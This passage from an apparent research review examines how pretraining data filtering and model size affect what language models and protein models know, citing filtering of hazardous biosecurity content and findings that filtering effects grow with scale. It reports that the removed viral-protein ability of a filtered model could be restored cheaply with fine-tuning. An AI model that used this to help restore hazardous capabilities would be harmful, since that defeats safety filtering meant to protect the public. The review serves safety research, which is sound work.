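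Controlled experiments usually train both twins with the same settings. If the settings happen to suit one corpus better, the twins can differ by a few points for that reason alone. This could explain why O'Brien and colleagues' weakly filtered model scored 1.8 points higher than an unfiltered one, but the rise from 9.7% to 96.6% after varying the biographies is far too large to explain this way.

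Later training can also change how pretraining mixtures rank. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained models on nine mixtures of text and gave them all the same supervised fine-tuning. The correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.49 at 240 million parameters and 0.59 at 1 billion. On two tests it was negative at the smaller size, so the mixtures that scored higher after pretraining tended to do worse after fine-tuning. Nine mixtures is a small sample for estimating a correlation, and none of these three studies went beyond 1 billion parameters. All three also compare general-purpose corpora, so the 80% success rate should not be read as the chance that a finding about planted facts will hold in a larger model.

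### Filtering in deployed models

Developers already filter the pretraining text of large models, but they have published few measurements of the effect. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training text of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI has not released a version trained on unfiltered text, so outsiders cannot tell how much these steps changed the models' knowledge. The GPT-5 system card, *gpt 5*, describes filtering more generally, as a way to reduce personal information and help keep out harmful or sensitive content.

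Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models pretrained from scratch, one with and one without text that a classifier judged harmful. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the score above guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The experiment confirms that filtering can be selective, but the unfiltered model knew so little about hazardous subjects that there was little to remove. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and leave testing its resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

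Results on synthetic text can also fail to carry over to real text. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of their classifiers at separating harmful from harmless documents, but versions of the same model had written those documents. When they added this classifier as a second stage to the filter for real pretraining text, accuracy on the hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling.

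The effect of filtering has so far grown with model size, both in Rathi and Radford's token filtering and in models of proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while the filtered ones gained only about a third as much. Both improved equally on other proteins. But someone who had the removed data could undo the damage to the 3-billion-parameter model with at most about $80 of computing time.

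It is harder to predict how much training would restore a filtered ability in larger models. The share of the pretraining tokens needed to restore the protein models' ability to predict viral sequences grew with model size, the opposite of Rathi and Radford's result for language models. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release a model's weights. But *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines (2026), calls using data curation to reduce dangerous capabilities an active research question, not an established solution.

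### Findings tested at more than one size

| Finding | Sizes tested | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from text in one fixed form are hard to extract | 124 and 682 million parameters from scratch; 7 and 70 billion with new articles | No cure from size in models trained from scratch; milder failure in pretrained models |
| Models store more facts than they can recall | 1 to 27 billion | Far more facts stored, but recall failures remain |
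| Filtering weakens a chosen subject | 61 million to 1.8 billion for text; 8 million to 3 billion for proteins | Stronger effect in larger models |
| Elementary text limits harder mathematics | 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion | Almost no difference on Grade 8 problems |
| Reinforcement learning extends reasoning just beyond the pretraining range | 100 million | Not tested with the same controlled pretraining |
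| Description length separates elicitation from new learning of planted facts | None | Not tested |

The evidence partly supports both views. The gap between storage and recall persists in large models, but its size in the experiments with fixed biographies is a poor estimate of its size in ordinary models, which are trained on more varied text and can reason before they answer.

A test that changes only the number of parameters is still missing. Wei and colleagues' *Hubble* models would suit it, since the versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters learned from the same planted biographies. Researchers could fine-tune both on questions about half of the people, then compare their accuracy on the other half, grouping people by how often their biographies appeared in pretraining. If the larger model could complete more of the original biographies but correctly answered no larger share of the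 questions about them, size would have improved storage but not extraction.
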